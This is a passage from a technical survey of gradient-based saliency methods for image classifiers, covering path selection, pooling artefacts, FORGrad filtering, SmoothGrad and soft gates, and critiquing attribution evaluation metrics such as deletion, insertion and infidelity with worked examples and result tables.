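The sum has one term for each pair of a unit i in the first layer and a unit j in the second. Each term multiplies the pre-activation of unit i, ui · x + bi, by the weight wji between the units and the weight cj from unit j to the output. The gates gi and gj make the term zero unless both units are on. Each remaining term is an affine function of the input and gives the contribution of the path through i and j to the output. The contribution of a wider path, with several units per layer, is the sum of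 the contributions of the single paths inside it.

Their example has the units u1 = ReLU(x2 − x1), u2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4) and v = ReLU(u1 − u2 + 2), and the output v − 1. At (x1, x2) = (1, 4), all three units are on and the output is 3. The path through u1 contributes x2 − x1 = 3, the path through u2 contributes 4 − x1 − x2 = −1, and the biases after u1 and u2 contribute 2 − 1 = 1.

The full gradient is (−2, 0), where the second entry is zero because the effects of x2 along the two paths cancel. Lim and colleagues consider this a mixed message, since one path supports the positive class and the other opposes it. They use only the path through u1, which gives (−1, 1).

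Whether this is an improvement depends on the size of the change we want to explain. The full gradient correctly gives no effect for a small change in x2. But setting x2 to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, and the path through u1 reflects this drop while the full gradient does not. Setting x1 to zero raises the output by 2, as the full gradient implies, whereas the path implies an increase of only 1.

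A large network has too many paths to list, so the method builds one wide path from the output downwards:

1. For each unit in the last hidden layer, multiply its activation by its weight to every class.
2. Turn these products into shares that sum to 1 across the classes, using the softmax function.
3. Keep the units with the largest shares for the target class, up to a chosen number called the width. Drop any whose share is no larger than 1 divided by the number of classes.
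4. Move down a layer and repeat, counting only effects that pass through the units already kept.
5. Stop after a chosen number of layers, called the depth. Below that, use the ordinary gradient.

Suppose the only rival class in the example has a fixed score of zero. The shares are then 0.95 for u1 and 0.27 for u2. With a threshold of 0.5, only u1 stays.

This is a backward mask because the activations and gates come from the original forward pass. The map multiplies the path's weights by the input, so input times gradient is the natural method to compare it with. Lim and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and a small network on CIFAR-10.

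| Network | Test | Input × gradient | Best other method | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
| VGG-16 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.215 | 0.168 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18 | Insertion | 0.689 | 0.762 | 0.805 |
| ResNet-18 | Deletion | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 network | Insertion | 0.742 | 0.790 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10 network | Deletion | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.239 |

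Selecting a path improved insertion on all three networks. It clearly improved deletion on only one, and made it much worse on CIFAR-10, where even the plain gradient scored better (0.198). A path chosen because it supports the class can identify enough pixels to produce the prediction but miss others that also support it, which would help insertion more than deletion.

Separate paths can also divide an explanation into parts. Lim and colleagues started from different units in the last hidden layer and obtained one map of a fox's eyes and another of its ears. When the classifier labelled a photograph of a mantis "prison", the path for that label highlighted background that resembled bars. These are selected examples, but they show a use for separate paths that a combined map does not have.

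### Is the masked network still the network being explained?

A masked network computes a different function, so its map is informative about the original only if the two functions are suitably related. Feedback does little to ensure this because it favors any change that raises the chosen score. In the running example, it raises f from 3 to 6. Applied to the opposite output, −f, it closes h1 and h4, keeps h2, and raises the score from −3 to 3. The two gated networks therefore support opposite conclusions about the same input. Their maps can show which evidence is available for each class, but not why the original network preferred one.

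Freezing units is a milder change because it preserves the output and every activation on the current input. But the frozen network responds differently from the original when the input changes. With h2 frozen, raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 3 to 3.2. In the original network, the same change lowers the output to 2.9.

One can still test whether a map from a masked network describes the original network. Khakzar and colleagues used the selected units only to make the map, then removed pixels and ran the full network. Their good results are therefore evidence about the original network, which a high score in the masked network would not be.

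They also show that the plain gradient is not always the best guide to what happens when many pixels change. Dropping units with a contribution score of zero does not change the gradient, so pathway gradient differs from the plain gradient only when it drops units that contribute. Its better maps therefore come from leaving out part of the network's actual gradient.

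## Softening hard gates and pooling switches

Because gates and pooling switches are all-or-nothing, a tiny change in the input can remove a unit's backward signal or move it to a neighbour. Several methods smooth this signal without changing the prediction, by filtering it, averaging it over similar inputs, or replacing the gates and switches with fractional values.

### How max-pooling leaves a checkerboard

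Max pooling passes the backward signal only to the largest activation in each window, so two-by-two windows that don't overlap leave at least three quarters of the entries below the layer at zero, however smooth the signal above it is. For example, if six units in windows of two have activations (3, 2), (1, 5) and (4, 0), and a signal of 1 reaches each window, the units receive (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

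| Pooling | Signal passed to the six units |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

In two dimensions, the gaps form an irregular checkerboard. The convolutional layer below spreads each entry over nearby positions, which fills some of the gaps, but the next pooling layer makes new ones.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this checkerboard pattern with the Fourier transform. A checkerboard consists largely of high frequencies, meaning waves that rise and fall within a few pixels. They plotted the strength of each frequency in the gradient and fitted a line to the plot. The less steeply the line falls, the more fine detail the gradient contains.

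In a trained ResNet50 with max-pooling between its blocks, the gradient's high-frequency power jumped at each pooling layer as it passed back from output to input. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so the cause is the architecture rather than training. Average pooling produced much less high-frequency power. VGG16 gave similar results, and its convolutional layers smoothed the gradient between pooling layers.

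The jumps alone are weak evidence because the gradient grid also changes size at each pooling layer, and Muzellec and colleagues warn against comparing slopes across sizes. Comparing maximum and average pooling at the same layer avoids this problem. But in ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues also replaced strided convolutions, which skip positions to shrink the grid, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of max-pooling. VGG16 has no strided convolutions, so it isolates that effect better.

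Strided convolutions can also leave regular patterns. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes how their backward pass inserts zeros between the signal's entries and then applies the filter, which may not fill the gaps evenly. For example, with a filter of width 3 and a stride of 2, positions alternately receive signal from one output and from two. This may explain why some high-frequency power remained in ResNet50 even with average pooling.

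### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues remove the gradient's high frequencies with a filter called FORGrad. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, discards frequencies above a cut-off, and transforms the rest back. The attribution method then uses the filtered gradient.

To argue that the discarded part is mostly noise, they used the gradient to predict how the output changes when the input changes. Filtered gradients predicted almost as well as the full gradient, and much better than shuffled gradients or gradients of zero. But the prediction is the sum over pixels of the gradient times the input change, so high frequencies in the gradient matter only if the input change contains them too. A filtered gradient can predict the effect of smooth changes well and still miss the effect of fine-grained ones, such as adversarial perturbations.

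The best cut-off differs between networks and attribution methods, so they tune it for each combination:

1. Compute filtered maps for 1,280 ImageNet images at many cut-offs, from 224 (no filtering) down to almost nothing.
2. Score each map by its insertion result minus its deletion result, which they call faithfulness.
3. Keep the cut-off with the highest average score.

For the gradient times the input on ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10. At 5, the maps became too diffuse to read. The tuned filters were then tested on 1,280 other images. The table's second measure, μFidelity, is the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the fall in the output when those pixels are removed. Higher values are better on both measures.

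| Method on ResNet50 | Faithfulness | With FORGrad | μFidelity | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gained the most. RISE, which runs the network on many masked copies of the image and doesn't use the gradient, had the best score of any method, 0.41. RISE took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad and less than 1 for the filtered gradient.

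The filter helped less on a vision transformer, which has no pooling layers. There, the faithfulness of the plain gradient rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, faithfulness rose from −0.01 to 0.06 for the plain gradient but fell from 0.11 to 0.07 for integrated gradients.

### What tuning on the test implies

Using separate images for tuning and testing shows that the cut-off was not fitted to particular photographs, but not that the maps are better by any standard other than the one used for tuning. Since the tuning could also select no filtering, the tuned filter should do at least as well as the original on that measure, apart from chance differences between the two sets of images.

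Other measures are therefore more informative. μFidelity did not improve, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to its bias towards fine-grained maps. A control experiment supports this explanation, since meaningless maps of scattered pixels scored 0.31 while meaningless smooth blobs scored 0.14. The bias explains why μFidelity might miss a real improvement, but it is not evidence that there was one. The maps did become more stable under small changes to the image. The instability score fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for the plain gradient, although it rose slightly for integrated gradients.

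The size of the gain also depended on how the insertion and deletion tests replaced removed pixels. With random noise instead of a constant value, SmoothGrad's faithfulness rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. The plain gradient still improved from 0.17 to 0.28, but all of this came from insertion, while its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Insertion probably improved because a smooth map inserts connected patches, which a classifier can recognise more easily than scattered pixels. Smoothing helped pathway gradient in a similar way.

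FORGrad tunes only one number, which limits how closely it can fit the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which includes FORGrad in its comparison, goes much further and trains separate neural networks to produce maps that do well on the insertion and deletion curves. A high score on a test is weaker evidence of anything else when the method has more freedom to fit that test.

### Other rules for the pooling window

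We can also change how the signal passes through the pooling window instead of filtering out the checkerboard afterwards. RectGrad has an optional rule, called proportional redistribution, that divides the signal in proportion to the activations. Kim and colleagues added it because their hard threshold made RectGrad's maps look rough. In their test with a meaningless patch in every training image, RectGrad with this rule assigned a smaller share of its score to the patch than any other method did.

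In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) present a version of LRP that avoids dividing by small pre-activations, because doing so can inflate scores. It keeps the hard choice in max-pooling, which it treats as a convolution with a weight of 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere. If several entries tie for largest, each gets a weight of 1.

Satkiewicz and colleagues use a softmax. If a1, …, am are the activations in a window, unit i receives the fraction

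pi = exp(ai / τ) / Σj exp(aj / τ)

of the signal. The temperature τ controls how evenly the rule divides it. As τ approaches zero, the largest entry gets everything. These fractions are also the probabilities that each entry would win if we added independent random noise of a particular kind, from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, to all the entries.

In the running example, a signal of 2 reaches the window that contains h1 and h4. The table shows what each rule passes to each unit. The softmax uses τ = 0.3, and the table omits the other factors in Nyiri and Gibaru's method.

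| Rule | h1 = 3, h4 = 2 | h1 = 2.01, h4 = 2 | h1 = h4 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Relative LRP | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Proportional | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.002 and 0.998 | 1 and 1 |
| Softmax | 1.93 and 0.07 | 1.02 and 0.98 | 1 and 1 |

Relative LRP removes the arbitrary choice between tied units, but it doubles the total signal at a tie and doesn't help with near-ties. The proportional and softmax rules both handle near-ties smoothly, but they differ when one unit is clearly larger. The proportional rule gives h4 40 percent of the signal, even though h1 would have to fall by a third before h4 affected the output, while the softmax rule gives h4 about 3 percent. However, the proportional rule gives the same result if we double all the activations, whereas the softmax rule needs a temperature that suits their scale.

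Both rules also change the sum of the contribution scores. The scores of h1 and h4 sum to 6 with the ordinary gradient but to 5.2 (3.6 + 1.6) with the proportional rule, because that rule replaces the largest activation with a weighted average that includes smaller ones.

### SmoothGrad as an average over gate patterns

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

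SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σk ∇f(x + εk).

The noise εk comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 noisy copies and a noise level of 5 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values.

In a ReLU network, each noisy copy has its own pattern of gates and switches, which determines its gradient. With enough copies, SmoothGrad is therefore the average of the gradients for all patterns, weighted by the probability that the noise produces each pattern. Suppose the noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.42 for each input, so that x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of 0.6. At (2, 1), h2 is on in 95 percent of the copies and h3 in the other 5 percent, and h1 wins the pooling window in 99 percent. The average gradient is (−1.10, 5.08), compared with (−1, 5) without noise.

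*DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, uses the same kind of averaging and shows that it amounts to smoothing with a Gaussian kernel. It smooths across neighbouring inputs, whereas FORGrad smooths across neighbouring pixels of one map. If one unit in a pooling window is clearly the largest, it wins in nearly every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad leaves the gaps around it. The regular pattern from a strided convolution also stays in the same place. This may be why SmoothGrad gained so much from FORGrad.

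Averaging can also blur a useful signal. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which concerns weather forecasting, finds that noise in the input of a convolutional network shifts the attribution map sideways. Averaging several shifted maps therefore turns a sharp peak into a wide, low one.

SmoothGrad's results are mixed. In tests by Muzellec and colleagues, it raised the gradient's faithfulness from 0.18 to 0.23 and cut its instability from 0.67 to 0.22, but took about 60 times as long. In retraining tests by Kim and colleagues, it scored 0.5536 for removing the top pixels and 0.4444 for removing the bottom ones, about the same as removing pixels at random.

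### A gate that averages over noise

Satkiewicz and colleagues replace this repeated sampling with a formula that softens the gates in a single backward pass. They first posted the method in July 2025 and have since revised it.

Suppose nearby inputs give a unit pre-activations that follow a normal distribution with mean z and standard deviation σ. The average value of the gate is then the probability that the pre-activation is positive. A draw from this distribution is z + σu, where u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is positive when u > −z/σ, and since the normal distribution is symmetric, the probability of this is

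average gate = Φ(z/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that u is below t. The soft gate is Φ(z/τ), with a temperature τ in place of σ. It is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 0 or 1 as z moves away from zero.

The forward pass still uses the original ReLUs and max-pooling, so every activation and the prediction stay the same. Only the backward pass uses the soft gates and the softmax weights. Smoothing the forward pass too would change the activations in later layers and could change the prediction.

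With the temperatures that Satkiewicz and colleagues use, 0.6 for ReLU and 0.3 for max-pooling, the running example at (2, 1) gives these values.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Signal at the activation | Soft gate | Signal at the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| h2 | 1 | −3 | 0.95 | −2.86 |
| h3 | −1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| h4 | 2 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The input x1 gets 1.93 − 2.86 − 0.24 + 0.07 = −1.10, and x2 gets 1.93 + 2.86 + 0.24 = 5.03. The inactive unit h3 now has a small influence, which may be desirable for a unit close to its threshold.

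The effect is larger near x1 = x2, where h2 and h3 swap places. The SmoothGrad values in the table use the same noise as before, in the limit of infinitely many copies.

| Input | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Soft gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (−1, 5) | (−1.10, 5.08) | (−1.10, 5.03) |
| (2, 1.9) | (−1, 5) | (−1.87, 5.87) | (−1.87, 5.86) |
| (1.9, 2) | (−3, 7) | (−2.13, 6.13) | (−2.13, 6.13) |

The inputs (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2) are almost the same, but their gradients are very different. Soft gates give the two inputs similar maps, which nearly match those from SmoothGrad.

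The match is close because the example has only one layer of ReLUs. In a deeper network, the signal along a path is multiplied by one gate per layer, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the gates vary independently. For example, suppose u = ReLU(x) feeds v = ReLU(u), with x = −0.6 and τ = 0.6. Noise on x opens both gates together with probability 0.16, so the average gradient is 0.16. The soft gates are 0.16 for u and 0.5 for v, whose pre-activation is 0, so their product is only 0.08. Satkiewicz and colleagues state the independence assumption, but gates in neighbouring layers of a trained network are unlikely to satisfy it.

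Soft gates also weaken paths through units that are only slightly active. If a path passes through ten units, each with a pre-activation of 0.6 and so a gate of 0.84, it keeps only 18 percent of its signal. Softening therefore favours strongly active paths, much as the stabiliser in LRP does. In the path game from *Playing the Network Backward*, a path ends when it reaches an inactive unit. A soft gate would be the probability that the path continues.

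Using one temperature for all ReLUs makes sense only if pre-activations vary on a similar scale throughout the network. Satkiewicz and colleagues derive the rule for ReLUs that follow batch normalisation, which brings the pre-activations closer to a common scale. Both of their ReLU networks use batch normalisation.

### Results for soft gates

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their maps on 1,000 ImageNet images with five measures:

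- **Infidelity** replaces random patches with noise, uses the map to predict the change in the class score, and averages the squared error.
- **Focus** uses mosaics of several photographs and checks how much of the map falls on those of the target class.
- **Faithfulness correlation** compares the total score of a set of patches with the fall in the class score when they are replaced.
- **Monotonicity correlation** checks whether pixels with larger scores have larger effects when changed.
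- **Maximum sensitivity** is the largest relative change in the map when the image changes slightly.

Lower is better for infidelity and maximum sensitivity, and higher is better for the rest.

| Network and method | Infidelity | Focus | Faithfulness corr. | Monotonicity corr. | Max. sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| ResNet50, soft gates | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.119 |
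| ResNet50, SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.639 |
| ResNet50, SmoothGrad with soft gates | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.352 | 0.220 |
| VGG11, gradient | 100.1 | 0.544 | 0.457 | 0.316 | 0.898 |
| VGG11, soft gates | 16.3 | 0.614 | 0.606 | 0.375 | 0.212 |
| VGG11, SmoothGrad | 52.0 | 0.562 | 0.513 | 0.385 | 0.781 |
| VGG11, SmoothGrad with soft gates | 14.0 | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.309 | 0.398 |

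Soft gates improved on the plain gradient on every measure for both networks. They took little extra time. Processing ten images on ResNet50 took 0.10 seconds with soft gates, compared with 0.06 for the plain gradient and 2.6 for SmoothGrad.

The full comparison covers four procedures, each with and without soft gates. The other two are FusionGrad, which adds noise to the weights as well as the image, and gradient ascent. Across both networks, soft gates improved 33 of 40 results, worsened 3 and made no clear difference to 4. All seven exceptions are correlation measures for SmoothGrad or FusionGrad, possibly because averaging over noise already provides part of the benefit.

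However, soft gates do more than reproduce the effect of SmoothGrad, which reduced infidelity on ResNet50 only from 83.3 to 66.9. The difference may be because soft gates smooth every layer by a fixed amount, while noise in the image may hardly change the gates in some layers. SmoothGrad also has sampling error because it uses a limited number of noisy copies of the image.

Infidelity fell by a factor of 14, while the correlations rose by about 0.15. Infidelity is a squared error, so it depends partly on how well a map predicts the average fall in the class score, which a correlation ignores. A map that predicts this average better can therefore have much lower infidelity, even if it ranks the patches only somewhat better.

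Changing one temperature at a time separates the effects of soft ReLUs and soft pooling. On ResNet50, lowering the ReLU temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 raised infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5. Lowering the pooling temperature to 0.01, which makes pooling almost hard again, left infidelity almost unchanged at 5.8 but raised maximum sensitivity from 0.119 to 0.332. On VGG11, which has more pooling layers, the same change lowered infidelity from 16.3 to 9.1 and raised maximum sensitivity from 0.212 to 0.555. Soft pooling thus made the maps more stable but did not account for the lower infidelity, and on VGG11 it made infidelity worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hard pooling is the main problem with gradient maps.

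Satkiewicz and colleagues chose the temperatures partly by testing them on smaller sets of validation images, balancing measured results against visual clarity. Unlike FORGrad, they did not optimise a single score, but their results also involve some tuning.

It is less clear how much the maps depend on the class. On ResNet50, the correlation between the maps for the correct class and a random class averaged 0.06 with soft gates and 0.03 with the gradient, but positive and negative correlations cancel in these averages. The standard deviation was 0.42 with soft gates and 0.23 with the gradient, so maps for two classes were more often similar, or similar with the signs reversed, when the gates were soft.

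### Changing the slope to find better images

A modified backward signal can also guide activation maximisation, which looks for an image that gives a chosen unit the highest possible value, usually by starting from noise and repeatedly moving in the direction of the gradient. Inactive units make this difficult. If the function to maximise is the sum of ReLU(x) over all pixels x between −1 and 1, the best image is entirely white, but a pixel that starts below zero has a zero gradient and never changes.

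*Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) uses a method called ProxyGrad to pass gradients through inactive ReLU units. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero. ProxyGrad keeps the ordinary ReLU in the forward pass but uses the leaky ReLU's slope in the backward pass, so an inactive unit passes back s times the gradient it receives.

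Using a leaky ReLU in both passes does not always help. With a slope of 0.1, the function LReLU(x) + LReLU(−0.2x) is 0.98 at x = 1 but has a second, much lower peak of 0.1 at x = −1. For negative x its slope is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so a search that starts there moves toward x = −1. Raising the leaky slope above 0.2 in the backward pass alone would make the computed gradient positive and lead the search to x = 1.

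Linse and colleagues generated images for the classes of a trained ResNet18 and scored them with the original network. After 10 steps without any constraint on the image, the average class score was about 50 with ProxyGrad and 40 with the ordinary gradient. After 500 steps, the averages were about 330 and 300. Using leaky ReLUs in both passes tended to give lower scores than using the original network. The backward slope can also be too large. At 0.3, images for the class "poncho" turned into something like animal faces.

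Unlike the soft gate, a fixed slope passes the same fraction of the signal however far a unit is below its threshold. In the running example, a slope of 0.075 reduces the signal of 5 at h3 to 0.375, and it would do the same if the pre-activation were −10 instead of −1. At −10, the soft gate would pass almost nothing.

Satkiewicz and colleagues use soft gates for a similar search that starts from a photograph. They take five steps in the softened direction and use the total change in the image as the attribution map. On ResNet50, this gave an infidelity of 5.4, compared with 29.5 for the same search with the gradient. After ten steps towards the class "ostrich", photographs without ostriches developed recognisable necks, eyes and beaks.

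### Does a softened signal still explain the network?

Leaving the forward pass unchanged preserves the original network's prediction, but the map may not describe how the network produced it. With one layer of ReLUs and no pooling, the softened signal is the gradient of a slightly different network, in which a smooth curve replaces each ReLU. With several layers, the softened signal is generally not the gradient of any function, because the backward pass uses soft gates while the activations come from hard ones.

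The size of the change determines what the map describes well. At (2, 1.9), the gradient with respect to x2 is 5 and the softened signal is 5.86.

| Increase in x2 | Actual change in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by soft gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.17 |

The gradient is exact until x2 = 2, where h2 switches off and h3 switches on. Beyond that point, the softened signal is more accurate because it already includes some of h3's effect. But it doesn't replace crediting inactive units more fully. From (2, 1), raising x2 to 3 increases the output by 12, while soft gates predict an increase of 10.06, only slightly more than the gradient's 10.

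This helps to explain the test results. The infidelity test replaces whole patches of the image fed to the original network, so a low value is evidence about that network. But these changes are large enough to flip many gates, which gives an average over gate patterns an advantage over the slope at one point.

Smoothing can also hide how a network actually behaves. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by in effect explaining a smoother substitute for the network, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap". If a network responds to single pixels, a noisy gradient map is partly accurate.

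In the searches by Satkiewicz and colleagues, following the softened signal produced beaks and necks, while following the ordinary gradient of the same network mostly produced changes that looked like noise or an adversarial attack. Following either can raise the network's score. Someone who wants to know which visible features support a class may prefer the softened signal, but someone checking whether small, meaningless changes could alter the prediction needs the ordinary gradient.

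## How attribution quality is tested and where the tests disagree

An attribution map could be called good because it matches what the output depends on, differs between classes, changes little when the image does, highlights the object, or is easy to read. A map can have any of these properties without the others, and a method can pass each of the usual tests without explaining the network.

| Property | Usual test | What could pass without explaining the network |
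|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Remove or restore pixels in order of their scores and watch the output | A map that outlines the main object whatever the class |
| Class sensitivity | Compare the maps for two classes | Fresh random noise for each class |
| Stability | Change the image slightly and compare the maps | The same map for every image |
| Localisation | Measure how much of the map falls on the object | An object detector that never uses the classifier |
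| Visual clarity | Show the maps to people | An edge detector |

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure stability by the largest change in the map as the image varies within a small distance of the original. They point out that a map that is the same for every image gets the best possible score. Their measure also depends on scale, since dividing every score in a map by 100 divides the change by 100. This may partly explain why two methods built from squared gradients had instability scores of 0.003 in tests by Muzellec and colleagues, while the plain gradient scored 0.67. Satkiewicz and colleagues avoid the dependence on scale by dividing the change by the size of the map.

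To test class sensitivity, Satkiewicz and colleagues correlate the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. Of 11 methods tested on ResNet50, gradient ascent had the lowest correlation, 0.002, but its maps look mostly like noise and it was the second least stable method. So although a low correlation is necessary for a class-specific explanation, it does not show that the map explains either class.

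The mosaic test of localisation also penalises maps that highlight every object regardless of class. But any localisation test penalises an accurate map if the network relies on the background.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes the highest-scoring features first, and insertion restores them first. In the running example at (2, 1), with zero as the replacement value, the output changes as follows.

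| Order | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| x2 first (gradient × input) | 3, −2, 0 | 0, 7, 3 |
| x1 first (guided backpropagation × input) | 3, 7, 0 | 0, −2, 3 |

The output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the gradient times the input does better on both tests. The value 7 is the network's output at (0, 1), where h2 is off and h3 is on. The affine function that the network computes around (2, 1) would give 5 there, so even this small test uses an input outside the region that the gradient describes.

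Removing pixels causes a larger problem with photographs, because an image with thousands of black pixels is unlike anything in the training set. The output may fall because the image looks damaged rather than because it has lost evidence. Srinivas and Fleuret found that, for several methods, removing the top-scoring pixels changed VGG16's output about as much as removing random ones.

Muzellec and colleagues ran a control that shows the same effect. They made one set of meaningless maps by placing a smooth blob at a random position, and a second set by scattering the blob's pixels over the image.

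| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |

Randomly scattered pixels do almost as well as the gradient on deletion, but insertion separates the two clearly, which is a good reason to report both tests. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest removing the lowest-scoring pixels first instead. This still damages the image, but the output should barely change if the map is good, so random damage no longer helps a method's score.

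Deletion and insertion can also disagree when there is no damage. Suppose a network outputs 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4c, and a, b and c are all 1, so the output is 1. Keeping only a gives 0.6 and keeping only c gives 0.4, so insertion favours a map that ranks a first. But removing a changes nothing, because b keeps the pooled maximum at 1, while removing c lowers the output to 0.6. Deletion therefore favours a map that ranks c first.

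Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. One checks whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction, another checks whether the prediction depends on them, and the third is infidelity. They argue that the reversals do not come from measurement error. A heatmap can be interpreted in several ways, and each measure tests a different interpretation. The choice of measure should therefore depend on the use. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark needs to know what happens when the watermark is removed, while someone looking for the smallest sufficient evidence needs to know whether the selected features support the prediction on their own.

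### Remove-and-retrain

Remove-and-retrain avoids the problem of damaged images by training new networks on them, but it then measures the accuracy of those networks, not the original. Shanklin and colleagues leave the test out of their comparison because all their measures apply to one fixed model.

Remove-and-retrain can fail a correct attribution map, as a dataset built by Yeh and colleagues shows. Each image has a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and the matching caption in the other. The trained network used only the picture. Its accuracy was 0.9 with the picture alone and 0.5, no better than guessing, with the caption alone. A faithful map for this network would therefore mark the picture. But if we erased every picture and retrained, the new network could use the captions instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the map would fail the test.

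Srinivas and Fleuret raise this objection and add that the positions of the missing pixels can become a cue. If a map marks an object precisely, erasing those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the object, and the new network can learn to recognise its outline. The test therefore measures how much information about the label is lost from the dataset when the marked pixels are erased. This matches what the original network uses only if that network uses all the information available.

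### Infidelity

Infidelity tests whether a map predicts the size of the change in the output. Let φ be the map and I a random change that we subtract from the input x. Yeh and colleagues define

infidelity = average of [Σ φi × Ii − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

The sum is the map's predicted fall in the output, and the second part is the actual fall. The average runs over the chosen distribution of changes.

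In the running example, we set one input to zero at a time. Zeroing x1 raises the output from 3 to 7, so the drop is −4, and zeroing x2 gives a drop of 5. The gradient, (−1, 5), predicts drops of −2 and 5, so its infidelity is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Guided backpropagation's map, (2, 2), predicts drops of 4 and 2, so its infidelity is 36.5, which is worse than the 20.5 of an all-zero map.

The best map depends on which changes we choose. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice.

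| Change to the input (2, 1) | Map with the lowest infidelity | Corresponding method |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny change to one input | (−1, 5) | Gradient |
| One input set to zero | (−2, 5) | Removing one feature at a time |
| Random groups set to zero, with Shapley weights | (−1.5, 6) | Shapley values |
| Both inputs set to zero | Any map with 2φ1 + φ2 = 3 | Any method whose scores sum to the change |

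The last row includes (1.5, 0), which gives x2 a score of zero. Low infidelity is therefore informative only if the changes are varied enough to separate the features. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches, arguing that removing scattered pixels loses little information because their neighbours remain.

They also directly compute the map with the lowest infidelity for this choice. On ImageNet it scored 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the gradient, but it was the least stable of the seven maps they tested. Satkiewicz and colleagues, whose soft gates did especially well on infidelity, acknowledge that any distribution of changes introduces its own bias. They adjusted several standard settings to suit images, including replacing patches instead of single pixels. These choices are sensible, but they show that a single reported score depends on many decisions.

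### A measure that rewards scattered maps

μFidelity, which correlates the total score of each random set of pixels with the fall in the output, favours high-frequency maps even when they are random. In the control experiment by Muzellec and colleagues, random scattered pixels scored 0.31, not far below the gradient's 0.39.

This could happen if the sets differ in size. A larger set contains more of any evenly scattered map and also lowers the output more, so the two numbers rise together. Using sets of equal size would remove this source of correlation.

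The bias is large enough to affect comparisons between real methods. RISE had the best insertion-minus-deletion score but the lowest μFidelity, 0.34, barely above that of random scattered pixels. Its smooth maps probably raise the first score and lower the second. Different amounts of filtering often maximised the two measures. When a method changes how smooth a map is, neither score alone can show whether the map has become more faithful.

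### Why guided backpropagation scores well

Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class, but it scores better than the plain gradient on several standard measures. The first three rows come from Muzellec and colleagues, who used ResNet50, and the last from Yeh and colleagues.

| Measure on ImageNet | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.31 |
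| μFidelity (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two findings are compatible because none of these measures compares the maps for two classes. Each uses one map per image, normally for the class that the network predicts. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and the network usually predicts that object's class, so a map that always highlights the main object will rank the right pixels first.

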